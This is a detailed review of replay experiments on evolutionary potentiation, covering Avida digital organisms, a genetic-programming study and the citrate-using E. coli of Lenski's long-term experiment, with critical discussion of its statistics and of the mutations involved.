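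Escaping parasites led hosts to harder functions because switching back and forth between two easy ones did not work. Zaman and colleagues found that individual parasites often came to perform four or five functions, so they could still infect types of host that had become rare. Most of the functions left for hosts to try were harder. When the team instead picked a single resistant host and then a single parasite able to infect it, round after round, the parasites lost this accumulated range. Host complexity, measured by the number of NAND operations in the hardest function a host performed, then did not differ significantly from complexity in populations without parasites (*p* = 0.43).

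They also tested whether parasites had to evolve in response to the hosts to make the hosts more complex. In one treatment, new hosts faced a fixed mixture of parasites saved from the midpoint of an earlier run. In another, the mixture changed over time exactly as it had in the earlier run, whatever the new hosts did. Both treatments produced more complex hosts than evolution without parasites (*p* = 0.003 and *p* = 0.034), but much less complex ones than coevolution. The fixed mixture gives the cleaner comparison, because hosts in 30 of the populations with the changing mixture drove the parasites extinct and so evolved without them for part of the run.

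These results partly address the complaint about the staircase. Coevolution produced pressure towards harder functions, even though the experimenters had not written that pressure into the rewards. They still chose the list of functions, however, and made every one useful.

### Restarting a lineage at every step

Ferguson and Ofria (2023), in *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms*, used replay experiments to measure when, within one population's history, a new trait became likely. Lenski's laboratory had already run similar experiments on the citrate-eating bacteria. Blocking mutations or adding parasites doesn't show this timing, because each changes the conditions for a whole run.

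Their trait was a simple form of learning. Each organism followed a path by reading a number, the cue, and then carrying out the matching instruction to move forward, turn left or turn right. The cue for forward was always 0, so a genome could have the correct response built in. The cues for left and right were random numbers assigned at birth, and an organism had to discover what they meant and remember it. Every path included a left turn before the first right turn, which made the task easier, because an organism that remembered its first unfamiliar cue as "left" could work out the other by elimination. Each correct move raised fitness by 25%, and mistakes lowered it.

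Ferguson and Ofria evolved 200 populations for 250,000 updates, or about 3,600 generations. In 16 populations (8%), the most common final genotype could learn. In 140, it instead used error correction, trying the same direction at every turn and backing up when that failed.

Ferguson and Ofria then traced the lineages of four of the 16 successful populations, as Lenski's team had done for EQU. They started 50 new populations from every 50th step up to step 1,000, each from a single organism with that step's genotype. Each new population ran only for the time that had remained in the original run when the genotype first appeared. The share that evolved learning is an estimate of that genotype's potentiation. Plotting these shares against the step number gives a rough curve of how the chance of learning changed along the lineage. They then ran 50 replays from every step in the stretches where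 the curve rose most steeply.

In all four lineages, one step accounted for a large part of the rise, between 36 and 64 percentage points.

| Lineage | Step with the largest jump | Chance of evolving learning | Immediate effect on fitness | Steps until learning appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 484 | rose to 92% | none | 53 |
| B | 104 | rose from 44% to 80% | beneficial | 91 |
| C | 279 | rose by 64 points | harmful | 26 |
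| D | 548 | rose by 50 points | none | 8 |

In lineage A, the chance of evolving learning changed greatly before any change was visible in behaviour. It stayed near the original 8% for hundreds of steps. At step 432, a mutation added a comparison instruction that had no effect on fitness, and the chance rose above 50%. It then fell to 20% by step 480 as mutations broke up some code that stored the cue for a left turn. Selection did not protect this code because the genome made no use of the stored cue. At step 484, a mutation made an important instruction in the main loop redundant, again with no effect on fitness, and the chance rose to 92%. Another mutation turned the spare instruction into a right turn at step 516. The comparison from step 432 came into use at step 525, and learning appeared at step 537.

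The largest jump came from a mutation that immediately lowered fitness. Organisms in lineage C could already learn in some trials, using a comparison that worked only if the left cue was the smaller number. The mutation, at step 279, replaced this comparison with a check for whether two numbers were equal, which destroyed the existing ability. Six steps later, another mutation combined with it to produce a much better version of that ability. This is the kind of stepping stone Covert's team had studied, but with a measurement of how much it changed the odds.

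Ferguson and Ofria also looked at the genotypes one or two mutations away from each point. In lineage D, the number of two-mutation changes that would produce learning rose from under 800 to over 100,000 at the critical step, which accounts for the jump. In lineage B, no learning genotype lay within two mutations before or after the critical step, so counting nearby solutions would not have identified that step. The mutation there let organisms avoid an endless loop, and Ferguson and Ofria could only suggest that it freed up execution time for later changes.

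### What a chosen lineage can show

Some of the rise in these curves was guaranteed. A population's chance of success at any moment is the average of its possible chances one step later, weighted by how likely each step is. Steps that raise the chance in some histories must therefore be balanced by steps that lower it in others. Researchers who replay only successful lineages will see the chance go from 8% to nearly 100% every time. They can still learn whether it climbed gradually or in jumps, and which mutations were responsible.

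Ferguson and Ofria also picked short lineages to save computing time. Three were the shortest of the 16, and the fourth was the shortest that had passed through error correction. They acknowledged that this could bias the results. A lineage that reached learning quickly may be one that happened to get a large jump.

Sampling noise also makes the estimates imprecise. With 50 replays per step and a true chance of 50%, a typical estimate is off by about 7 percentage points, and the difference between two neighbouring estimates by about 10. Even if the true chance stayed at 50% for 50 steps, the largest apparent jump would usually exceed 20 points. The jumps in the four lineages are well above that, but smaller bumps in the curves may be noise.

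### From four lineages to fifty

For the dissertation, Ferguson repeated the study at a larger scale with a harder task, in which the first turn could be in either direction. Only 50 of 4,000 populations (1.25%) evolved learning. This time Ferguson replayed all 50, which removed the bias from choosing short lineages. To save time, Ferguson started the replays at the first organism that could learn and worked backwards in intervals of 50 steps until the chance of evolving learning again fell to 20% or less.

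The largest single-step jump in each lineage ranged from 20 to 88 points, with an average of about 42. All 50 jumps were significant at the 5% level by Fisher's exact test, which compared 50 replays from before the step with 50 from after it. But the test assumes that Ferguson chose each step in advance, when it was the largest of at least 50. A strict correction for 50 comparisons lowers the threshold to *p* ≤ 0.001, which 32 of the lineages meet. Large jumps are clearly common in this system, but the evidence that every lineage had one is weaker.

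Some steps contained several mutations, so Ferguson ran further replays with the mutations separated. In 44 of the 50 lineages, a single mutation explained the jump. In two of the others, a pair of mutations raised the chance of learning when they occurred together, though each was lethal on its own.

Ferguson had expected the critical steps to be mostly harmful or neutral, reasoning that selection would probably have found a beneficial one anyway. Of the 50 steps, 28 had no significant effect on fitness, 21 were beneficial and only one was harmful, by less than 1%. The large harmful jump in lineage C now looks unusual. These results are compatible with those of Covert's team, who measured the effect of excluding all harmful mutations over a whole run, whereas Ferguson examined only the biggest jump in each lineage. Ferguson's results suggest that a search for turning points should not concentrate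 on harmful steps. Watching for new behaviour would not have worked either, because the behaviour stayed in the same category at 43 of the 50 critical steps.

The dissertation also includes a small version of the missing comparison with failures. Ferguson replayed ten populations that never evolved learning, two from each of the other five categories of behaviour. In seven of them the chance of evolving learning never rose above 6%, but in one it reached 46% before falling. Ferguson points out that if 50 populations succeeded, about 100 might be expected to have reached a 50% chance at some point, with half of them then failing. Finding the mutations that prevented learning from evolving would require replaying many more failed populations, which nobody has yet done in Avida.

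### Restarting whole populations

The 50-lineage study filled each new population with 3,600 copies of a single genotype, so a new mutation in that genotype could not be lost early by chance. Part of what looks like a sudden jump may be the difference between a mutation that has just occurred and one that has already spread through the population.

Another experiment in the dissertation, done with Ofria and Clifford Bohm, shows how much the rest of the population can matter. Its model was much simpler than Avida, with 512 organisms in a line, each with a single number as its genome. To reach the next fitness peak, a lineage needed six mutations in order. Each of the first five lowered fitness by a little over 10%, and the sixth brought a tenfold gain over the previous peak.

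Of 500,000 populations, 6,485 crossed one such valley within 5,000 generations. If a second crossing were as hard as the first, about 84 of these would have crossed another in the next 5,000 generations, but 902 did. After a crossing, the fitter organisms spread along the line and replace the old type. Those at the front compete with much less fit neighbours, so they can survive a few harmful mutations that selection would otherwise remove. Of 500 populations started at the beginning of such a spread, 87 crossed the next valley, compared with 20 of 10,000 started with no spread under way.

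When the team randomly rearranged the same organisms before restarting, the chance of crossing was much lower for most of the run. The genotypes and their proportions were unchanged, so the difference came from the organisms' positions. A replay from the most common genotype would have missed this effect, and Ferguson concluded that the earlier Avida replays, though valid, probably missed some intermediate stages.

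Ferguson and Lalejini (2026), in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, used replay experiments to study genetic programming, in which evolution searches for a program that solves a set problem. Their programs had to classify a number as small, large or neither. Only three of 1,000 populations found a perfect solution within 200 generations, while 529 got stuck at a best score of exactly 75%. Ferguson and Lalejini reproduced the three successful runs exactly by reusing their random seeds, this time saving the whole population at every generation. They then ran 100 replays from each saved generation, for a total of nearly 37,000 runs.

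In one population, the chance of a solution rose from 1% to 40% in a single generation, 36 generations before the solution appeared, while the best score stayed at 75%. The dominant lineage had no new mutation in that generation, so the cause must lie elsewhere in the population, but Ferguson and Lalejini did not identify it. In another population, the chance rose from 5% to 62% as the best score rose from 75% to 76%. In the third, the chance fell substantially before the decisive change at the very end.

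Large jumps therefore also occur when researchers restart from complete populations, at least in these three cases. Ferguson and Lalejini consider it an open question whether events that made success likely in one population would do the same in another. The method also needs at least one success, because if every replay from every point fails, the curve is flat at zero and cannot show which changes helped.

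### Organisms that passed a test by not replicating

Testing mutants in isolation, as Lenski described in 2003, has a weakness that Ofria discovered by accident. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes the story in its collection of researchers' first-hand accounts of experiments that surprised them. Ofria wanted to study how organisms adapt to high mutation rates while preventing them from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, Avida paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and removed the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

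Replication rates held steady at first, then rose. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, whereas inputs in the main environment varied. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test inputs, so they passed the filter and replicated quickly everywhere else. Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs too. This helped, but some organisms now randomly skipped the tasks that sped up their replication, so they had a fair chance of appearing slow during the test. Ofria solved the problem only by comparing each organism's replication rate with those of its ancestors and removing any that had become faster.

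Ofria did not report how many populations evolved this behaviour, or how many had the opportunity. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so their collection can't be used to estimate a rate either. They note that researchers usually treat such episodes as bugs to fix, and most had never been published. To find out whether the behaviour was nearly inevitable or a fluke, someone would have to restore the flawed test and repeat the experiment with many different seeds.

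## Citrate use in one of twelve E. coli populations, and the replay tests

Blount began studying the citrate-eating bacteria in 2004 as a graduate student in Lenski's laboratory. He later restarted their population from frozen samples, years before Ferguson and Ofria restarted lineages in Avida.

### Twelve flasks since 1988

Lenski started the experiment at the University of California, Irvine, on 24 February 1988 and moved it to Michigan State University four years later, according to Michigan State's *Evolution in Action*. Six of the twelve populations carry a mutation that lets them grow on the sugar arabinose. The mutation doesn't affect fitness in the flasks, but it makes colonies white instead of red on a test plate, so researchers can tell when cells from one flask have gotten into another. Ara−3, the population that evolved citrate use, is one of the six that cannot grow on arabinose.

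Each day a researcher transfers 1% of every culture into fresh medium. The bacteria multiply until they have used up the glucose, then stop growing until the next transfer. A population has to double log₂(100) ≈ 6.64 times a day to make up for the hundredfold dilution. Each doubling is one generation, so the 500 generations between frozen samples take about 75 days. At the start of the experiment, each culture reached about 500 million cells before a transfer and began the next day with about 5 million.

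The ancestor reproduces only by division, doesn't take up DNA from its surroundings, and has no active viruses in its genome. It also has no plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. All new variation therefore comes from mutation within the flask. Selection has mostly pushed the 12 populations in the same direction, so a trait in only one population stood out. All of them grow faster on glucose than the ancestor did, have larger cells and have lost the ability to use the sugar ribose, and at least three genes have mutated in every population. Zimmer (2008) reported in *A New Step In Evolution* that the bacteria by then bred 75% faster than the ancestor on average.

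The experiment is still running. In 2022, Lenski passed it to Jeffrey Barrick, a former postdoctoral researcher in his laboratory, then at the University of Texas at Austin. Barrick has since moved to Michigan State and taken the bacteria back there. Barrick (2025) reports in *Return of the coli* that the laboratory restarted the populations at 82,000 generations on 10 September 2025 and froze the 82,500-generation samples that November. The populations would have reached about 85,000 generations by December 2026 at the usual pace and without interruptions.

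Ara−3 was still the only population that could use citrate when the experiment reached 80,000 generations in August 2024, according to Barrick. In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) dispute what the trait shows about evolution but agree that no other population has evolved it. Ara−3 was 2,500 generations behind most of the other populations in 2024 because the laboratory had restarted it from frozen samples after contamination.

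### An unused food supply

The medium contains 139 micromoles of glucose per litre and 1,700 of citrate. Both molecules have six carbon atoms, so the citrate contains about 12 times as much carbon as the glucose. Lenski kept the glucose low to limit population size, hoping that beneficial mutations would then spread one at a time and be easier to follow.

The growth medium contains citrate to keep iron dissolved, which helps the bacteria absorb it, but the amount is far more than they need for this. Blount traced the amount to a 1940s recipe by Bernard Davis, who was using penicillin to isolate mutants and found that citrate made the penicillin kill more effectively. Nobody had a reason to reduce the amount later, and laboratories rarely revise the recipes of standard media.

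*E. coli* can break down citrate inside the cell and has a transporter that brings citrate in when there is no oxygen, but it cannot take up citrate when oxygen is present. Biologists call this inability Cit− and have long used it to help define the species. Cells that can grow on citrate in the presence of oxygen are Cit+. Some Cit+ strains from farms and clinics carry plasmids with another species' transporter, but before the long-term experiment, biologists had reported only one case, in 1982, of *E. coli* becoming Cit+ by mutation alone.

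A Cit+ cell in one of Lenski's flasks would have a large food supply that no other cell could use. Barrick compares this supply to a "private nutrient" in *'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU* (Mauger, 2025).

### The cloudy flask

The cultures get so little glucose that they are only faintly cloudy at the end of a day. Contaminating bacteria that can eat citrate make a flask much cloudier, so researchers check for extra cloudiness at every transfer. If they find contamination, they discard the culture and restart the population from its latest frozen sample.

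On 25 January 2003, Tim Cooper noticed that Ara−3 was cloudier than the other flasks. Its colonies had the colour, shape and smell of *E. coli*, but every earlier cloudy flask had turned out to be contaminated, so the laboratory discarded the culture. In March it restarted the population from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. On 10 April the laboratory manager, Neerja Hajela, found that the flask had clouded again, at about generation 33,127. Three days later it was about ten times as cloudy as the others.

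This time the laboratory gave the cells citrate as their only food, and they grew. None of the colonies from 8 April used citrate, but 70% to 97% of those from each of the next six days did.

The cells also had the ancestor's markers. They could not use arabinose, and they were sensitive to the virus T5 and resistant to the virus T6. Sequencing then revealed mutations in the genes *pykF* and *nadR* that were also present in earlier Ara−3 cells but in none of the other 11 populations. These results ruled out contamination by bacteria from outside the experiment or by cells from another flask.

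The second clouding does not count as another origin of the trait, because the sample frozen at 33,000 generations already contained a few citrate users. But the laboratory could easily have missed them. If the latest usable sample had been a few thousand generations older, the count might still be zero out of 12 populations.

### Tracing the first citrate users

To find when the trait arose, Blount's team took 1,280 colonies from seven frozen samples and tested them on a medium that detects even weak use of citrate. No colonies from generations 30,000, 30,500 or 31,000 tested positive. About 0.5% did at generation 31,500, 15% at 32,000 and 19% at 32,500, but the share fell to 1.1% at 33,000.

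If the team divided the colonies evenly, each sample supplied about 183, so 0.5% represents one colony and 1.1% represents two. The fall from 19% is much too large to be sampling error, but the date when citrate users first arose is less certain. By the rule of three, they could have made up as much as 1.6% of the population and still been absent from a sample of 183 colonies, and the team acknowledged that they may have arisen before 31,000 generations.

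The most likely cause of the fall is clonal interference. The first citrate users gained very little from the trait, because after the glucose ran out they barely grew, if at all, for many hours before they began to use citrate efficiently. A Cit− lineage with a new mutation for faster growth on glucose could therefore outcompete them. The citrate users recovered after further mutations improved their use of citrate, a process called refinement. Cit+ cells from later samples switch to citrate almost as soon as the glucose runs out. Between 33,000 and 33,500 generations, the citrate users became the majority, and the population grew several-fold.

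The citrate users did not completely replace the Cit− cells. When researchers mixed the two types in seven proportions, from 0.1% to 99.9% Cit−, every mixture moved towards about 1% Cit−. The Cit− cells start growing sooner after each transfer and grow faster on glucose, so they can persist as glucose specialists. Turner, Blount and colleagues (2023) found in *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* that citrate users also release other compounds that both types evolved to eat. The number of limiting foods in the flask rose from one to at least five.

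### Checking the other eleven populations

Citrate users had gone unnoticed in Ara−3 for at least 1,500 generations, and the same could have been true of other populations. Blount's team therefore searched the other 11, mostly in samples from generation 41,500. They put mixed cells into 220 cultures with citrate but no glucose, and no culture grew in 28 days. They also tested more than 3,500 individual colonies, and none used citrate.

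If the tested colonies were spread evenly, there were about 320 per population, enough to rule out citrate users that made up more than about 1% of the cells. The mixed cultures contained many more cells and could have revealed rarer citrate users, but only if those grew on citrate well enough to cloud the liquid within four weeks.

The search also sampled each population at only one point in its history. In Ara−3 the citrate users fell from 19% to 1.1% within 500 generations and could easily have died out. If another population had produced weak citrate users at 15,000 generations and lost them by 16,000, a search at 41,500 generations would have missed them.

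### What the two hypotheses predict

An ordinary mutation could not by itself explain the delay. The genome has about 4.6 million base pairs, and each population had produced billions of mutations by 30,000 generations, so on average every possible change to a single base pair had occurred many times in every population.

In a 2008 study, Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested whether the trait had needed only a rare mutation, such as the inversion of a particular stretch of chromosome, or had also depended on potentiation by an earlier mutation. The earlier mutation might be necessary for the final one to have any effect (epistasis) or to occur at all. For example, when a mobile piece of DNA inserts itself into a gene, it creates new sequences at its edges, and one of these might then mutate into a sequence that could not have arisen before.

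If only rarity mattered, Cit− cells from every generation should be equally unlikely to evolve the trait. Potentiation, by contrast, should raise the odds at some point in the population's history and keep them higher in the descendants of the cells in which they rose. The team therefore started replays from many generations, using only Cit− cells even when a sample already contained citrate users.

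### Three replay experiments

The first experiment repeated the original conditions as closely as possible, except that the cultures grew in unshaken test tubes. The team took three clones from each of 11 frozen samples and founded two populations from each clone. Six more populations founded from the ancestor brought the total to 72. The team propagated them for about 3,700 generations, checking for cloudy tubes every day and testing for citrate users every 250 generations.

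In four of the 72 populations the trait evolved again, after between 750 and 3,700 generations.

The second experiment was much quicker. The team grew cultures from the same clones and spread the cells on plates where citrate was the only food, so only citrate users could form colonies. They checked the plates for 59 days, long enough to catch cells that grew slowly or mutated while starving. Of 340 plates, five produced citrate users.

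The third experiment used the same method on a larger scale. The team tested 20 clones from each of 13 samples, with ten cultures per clone, plus 200 cultures of the ancestor. For each sample they picked colonies that looked as different from one another as possible, in case only certain types could evolve the trait. They spread about 40 trillion cells in all and watched the plates for 45 days. Eight of the 2,800 cultures produced citrate users.

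| Generation of starting clones | First experiment: populations with Cit+ | Second experiment: plates with Cit+ | Third experiment: cultures with Cit+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 0 of 6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 200 |
| 5,000 | – | – | 0 of 200 |
| 10,000 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 200 |
| 15,000 | – | – | 0 of 200 |
| 20,000 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 | 2 of 200 |
| 25,000 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 200 |
| 27,000 | – | – | 2 of 200 |
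| 27,500 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 | – |
| 28,000 | – | – | 0 of 200 |
| 29,000 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 200 |
| 30,000 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 200 |
| 30,500 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 30 | – |
| 31,000 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 | 1 of 200 |
| 31,500 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 30 | 1 of 200 |
| 32,000 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 30 | 2 of 200 |
| 32,500 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 200 |
| Total | 4 of 72 | 5 of 340 | 8 of 2,800 |

In the third experiment, seven of the eight plates that yielded colonies had more than one, and one plate had 137. Such jackpots, which Luria and Delbrück had described, imply that a mutation occurred while the culture was still growing, before the team spread it on the plates. But no colonies appeared for at least eight days, and on one plate they took 28. When the team put the same citrate users on fresh plates, they formed colonies in about two days, even among dense layers of Cit− cells, which suggested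 that another mutation had occurred on the original plates. Blount's team concluded that the trait needed two mutations, one before plating and one after, in addition to whatever had potentiated the clone.

### How strong the trend is

All 17 origins came from clones of generation 20,000 or later. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 71% of the replicates in the third experiment, and more than 80% in each of the other two, started from those generations. If the starting generation made no difference, all 17 would still come from generation 20,000 or later about 2% of the time, and nobody had chosen that cut-off in advance. The clustering in the first two experiments is more convincing, because all nine of their origins came from generation 30,500 or later, although fewer than half of their replicates started that late.

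Blount's team tested the trend by resampling. For the first experiment, a computer drew four of the 72 populations at random, without replacement, and averaged their starting generations. The team repeated this a million times for each experiment. The *p*-value is the share of draws whose average is at least as late as the observed one.

| Experiment | Average generation expected by chance | Average generation observed | *p* |
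|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24,917 | 31,750 | 0.0085 |
| Second | 26,382 | 32,100 | 0.0007 |
| Third | 22,571 | 27,563 | 0.0823 |

(The dissertation gives 28,382 as the expected average for the second experiment. The counts give 26,382, so this looks like a misprint, and the *p*-value is consistent with the lower figure.)

The largest experiment gave the weakest result, mainly because one clone from generation 20,000 produced citrate users in two of its ten cultures. Without those two cultures, the average generation would have been about 30,100. The two cultures are still compatible with contingency. If potentiation had happened just before generation 20,000 and every later clone were equally likely to evolve the trait, the expected average would be 28,600, close to the 27,563 observed. The resampling test is poor at detecting such an early change because most of the clones come after it.

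To combine the three results, the team converted each *p*-value to a z-score, which expresses it as a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. The scores are about 2.39, 3.20 and 1.39. Adding them and dividing by the square root of three gives

(2.39 + 3.20 + 1.39)/√3 ≈ 4.03,

which corresponds to a probability of about three in 100,000. The team reported it as below 0.0001. They also pointed out a bias in the opposite direction. Cells had become larger during the long-term experiment, so cultures of later clones contained fewer of them and had fewer chances to produce a citrate user.

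The third experiment produced far fewer citrate users than the team expected from the second, and they suspected that small differences in procedure were the cause. This makes it risky to compare success rates between experiments. The test relies on comparing clones from different generations within each experiment, and those clones all went through the same procedure.

### Mutation rates

The team also tried to measure how much the mutation rate had changed, using fluctuation tests on the ancestor and on seven clones that had produced citrate users in the replays. Because the team had chosen the clones for that success, reusing their replay results would have inflated the estimated rate. The team instead grew 280 new cultures from these clones, 40 from each, and another 280 from the ancestor.

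None of the ancestor's cultures produced a citrate user. Counting the third replay experiment as well, the team had tested 8.4 × 10¹² ancestral cells without finding one. By the rule of three, the ancestor's mutation rate is therefore at most

3/(8.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻¹³ per cell per generation.

The team knew of no lower limit from any experiment that had measured a mutation rate.

Two of the 280 cultures from the potentiated clones produced citrate users, so the share without any was 278/280. With about 1.1 × 10¹⁰ cells per culture, the rate is

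−ln(278/280)/(1.1 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 6.5 × 10⁻¹³,

or 6.6 × 10⁻¹³ in the team's own calculation. Zimmer's article put the odds at about one in a trillion, which is the right order of magnitude. A typical mutation at one base pair in *E. coli* is several hundred times more common, so even in these clones the trait needed either a rare kind of mutation or more than one.

With only two successes, the 95% confidence interval for the potentiated rate runs from 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 2.4 × 10⁻¹², which overlaps the ancestor's possible range of up to 3.6 × 10⁻¹³. Blount's team argued that the difference is still significant because the ancestor's upper limit is below the best estimate for the potentiated clones, but that comparison is not a reliable test. The potentiated clones supplied about 27% of the cells, so if all the cells had mutated at the same rate, both successes would have come from potentiated clones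 about 7% of the time. Adding the 9 × 10¹² cells that the team had tested without success from clones of the first 15,000 generations reduces this to about 2%. The fluctuation tests support the replays, but on their own they are not strong evidence, and they provide little information about the size of the increase.

A higher mutation rate across the whole genome could have explained why the potentiated clones evolved citrate use more often. Four of the other populations had such elevated rates by generation 20,000 because of defects in DNA repair. Ara−3 was not one of them, but the team checked the potentiated clones by measuring how often they regained the ability to use arabinose. The rate was 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per cell per generation in both the ancestor and the potentiated clones, and the two estimates differed by less than 1%, so the potentiated clones were not more mutable in general. These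 estimates are much more precise than those for citrate because there were many more mutants to count.

A flask population goes through about 500 million cell divisions a day as it regrows to 500 million cells. If citrate use arises at a rate of 6.6 × 10⁻¹³ per division, a potentiated population would produce a citrate user roughly once every 3,000 days, or 20,000 generations. The first replay experiment gives a similar figure. Its 30 populations from generation 30,500 or later ran for 3,700 generations each and produced four origins, or one per 28,000 generations. Both figures are based on only a few events, so the agreement may be partly luck, but they suggest that a potentiated population could easily go another 10,000 generations without evolving the trait.

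### How few lineages were tested

The replays used the ancestor shared by all 12 populations and evolved clones from Ara−3, but no evolved clones from the other 11. The results are good evidence that Ara−3 became more likely to evolve citrate use, but they don't show that it was unusual in this. If several other populations had also become potentiated by 30,000 generations, chance would have determined which one evolved the trait first. Replaying clones from the same generations of the other populations would test this.

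The number of independent clones was also smaller than the number of replicates. The first two experiments used the same 68 strains, which were two forms of the ancestor and two forms of each of 33 evolved clones, the original and one with a mutation that restored arabinose use. The third experiment reused those clones wherever it sampled the same generation. Combining the three *p*-values treats the experiments as independent, and shuffling individual replicates treats ten cultures of one clone like cultures of ten different clones. The evidence is therefore somewhat weaker than the combined *p*-value of three in 100,000 suggests. But it does not come from one or two exceptional clones, since no clone that succeeded in the first experiment did so in the second, and seven clones succeeded in the third.

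The counts also give only a rough date for the potentiation. A potentiated culture produced citrate users in two out of 280 tries, and at that rate 200 cultures of fully potentiated cells would produce none about a quarter of the time. The zeros at generations 25,000 and 28,000 in the third experiment could mean that potentiated cells had become rare in Ara−3, that the team happened to pick few of them, or that the ones it picked produced no citrate users by chance. Blount's team claimed only that some potentiating change had occurred by generation 20,000.

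### Replaying an extinction

Lenski's group later used the same method to study an extinction in Ara−3. The Cit− lineage disappeared after coexisting with the citrate users for more than 10,000 generations. Caroline Turner, Blount and Lenski suspected that a fitter type of citrate user had evolved and driven it out. According to the Long-Term Evolution Experiment website's summary of their 2015 study, they restarted the population from two frozen samples, one taken fewer than 500 generations before the extinction and the other several thousand generations earlier. They ran 20 replays from each sample for 500 generations.

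The Cit− cells survived in all 40 replays. They also survived in one replay that ran for 2,500 generations, and they spread again when the researchers put them back into the population after the extinction. If a superior competitor had made the extinction inevitable, the Cit− cells should have died out again, at least in the replays from just before it. Ordinary drift was also unlikely to be the cause, since thousands of Cit− cells should have gone into the new flask at every transfer. Turner, Blount and Lenski concluded that something had accidentally disturbed the conditions in the flask. However, survival in all 20 replays from the later sample is still consistent with a chance of extinction of up to about 14% per 500 generations, so the replays are better evidence against an inevitable extinction than against an unlikely one.

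## What made the citrate trait possible: the mutations behind it

The replay experiments gave good evidence that Ara−3 had become more likely to evolve citrate use, but they could not identify the mutations responsible. To find them, Blount, Barrick and colleagues sequenced 29 clones from different points in the population's history, nine of them citrate users, in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (2012). They divided the origin of the trait into potentiation (the increase in its likelihood), actualization (its first, weak appearance) and refinement. They started with actualization because a cell that can grow on citrate is easier to recognise than one whose descendants are slightly more likely to evolve that ability.

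### A silent gene behind a new promoter

The gene *citT* encodes the transporter that *E. coli* uses to take in citrate when there is no oxygen. The transporter exports succinate, a smaller molecule, in exchange. The gene's promoter, the stretch of DNA in front of it where cells start reading, does not work when oxygen is present, so *citT* was silent in the flasks.

All nine citrate users had two or more end-to-end copies of a 2,933-base-pair segment. The segment starts near the end of the gene *citG*, runs through *citT* and one other gene, and stops just inside *rnk*, a gene whose promoter is active when oxygen is present. In the ancestor, the *rnk* promoter comes after *citT* and has no effect on it. With two copies in a row, the *rnk* promoter at the end of the first copy comes before *citT* in the second copy and switches it on.

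The team checked this explanation by replacing *citT* with genes that make cells glow. Cells produced no light above background when the normal *citT* promoter controlled these genes. With the *rnk* promoter, they glowed most strongly around the time they stopped growing. With the new arrangement, they glowed much more weakly, but two evolved clones had small peaks at the same time.

The team then inserted the *rnk* promoter in front of the single copy of *citT* in a potentiated Cit− clone from generation 32,000, and the clone became Cit+. They also examined 13 Cit− descendants of a citrate user, and all 13 had lost the extra copies.

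The engineered clone could barely use citrate. After the glucose ran out, it took more than 60 hours to start growing on citrate, and then grew only briefly and erratically. In the long-term experiment, it would have been transferred to fresh medium long before then. It still had a 1.0% advantage over its parent in the same medium (95% confidence interval roughly 0.3% to 1.7%). Leon and colleagues note that early citrate users could take in a small fraction of the citrate each day, which may explain the advantage. Chance eliminates most new mutants with such a small advantage, so similar mutations may have arisen in Ara−3 and died out before one succeeded.

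### Two ways to strengthen the trait

The earliest known citrate user, from generation 31,500, had two copies of the segment and therefore one *citT* behind the new promoter. By generation 33,000 some citrate users had several more copies, including one with nine in a row and eight active *citT* genes. Such changes in copy number are common because repeated stretches of DNA easily recombine.

Blount and colleagues tested whether extra copies could explain the improvement by putting the new arrangement on a plasmid that exists in many copies per cell and moving that plasmid into the potentiated clone. The clone then switched quickly from glucose to citrate and grew about as well as a citrate user from generation 33,000.

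They also found a mutation next to *dctA*, the gene for a transporter that brings succinate into the cell. One of the two citrate users they sequenced from generation 33,000 carried this mutation. The other had the nine-copy array instead and grew better on citrate, so the team concluded that the *dctA* mutation was probably not what allowed the population to expand.

Erik Quandt, Barrick and their co-authors soon revised that conclusion. *Unpacking the past* (Dambrot, 2014) describes how they started with a citrate user that had more than 70 mutations and used conjugation, a bacterial form of mating, to transfer parts of its chromosome into the ancestor. They selected offspring that could live on citrate and used them as donors for another round with the ancestor. Mutations not needed for growth on citrate gradually dropped out. At the end, only the *citT* and *dctA* mutations remained in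 every genome. When the researchers gave the ancestor just those two mutations, it grew strongly on citrate.

The two transporters work as a cycle. CitT, the protein made from *citT*, can import citrate only by exporting succinate or a similar molecule, which the cell also needs for other purposes. DctA brings the succinate back, powered by the difference in proton concentration across the cell membrane, and CitT can then exchange it for more citrate. The *dctA* mutation also appeared at about the time the citrate users took over. Extra copies of *citT* remain a plausible alternative route to strong growth, since the plasmid produced it without the *dctA* mutation, at least in a potentiated clone.

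Quandt's result also complicated the idea of potentiation, because if two mutations are enough for the ancestor to use citrate well, none of the earlier mutations in Ara−3 can be strictly necessary for the trait. Barrick told Dambrot that the earlier mutations seemed to let evolution "follow a tenuous path". Without those mutations, the *citT* mutation might be harmful, in which case the first citrate users would die out before a second mutation could rescue them.

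### Three branches with different odds

In the 2012 study, the team had looked for potentiation in the population's family tree. Three branches of Cit− cells, C1, C2 and C3, had separated by generation 20,000 and coexisted for more than 10,000 generations before citrate users arose in C3. The team could assign 189 of the replay clones to a branch using mutations that distinguish the three.

| Branch | Clones tested in the replays | Clones that produced Cit+ mutants | Share |
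|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 55 | 2 | 3.6% |
| C2 | 97 | 2 | 2.1% |
| C3 | 37 | 8 | 21.6% |

Blount and colleagues inferred at least two potentiating changes from these counts. Clones from all three branches could produce citrate users, while the ancestor never had, which suggests that one change happened before the branches separated. C3 clones produced citrate users much more often than clones from the other two branches (*P* = 0.0003), which suggests that another change happened within C3. The difference between C1 and C2 was not significant.

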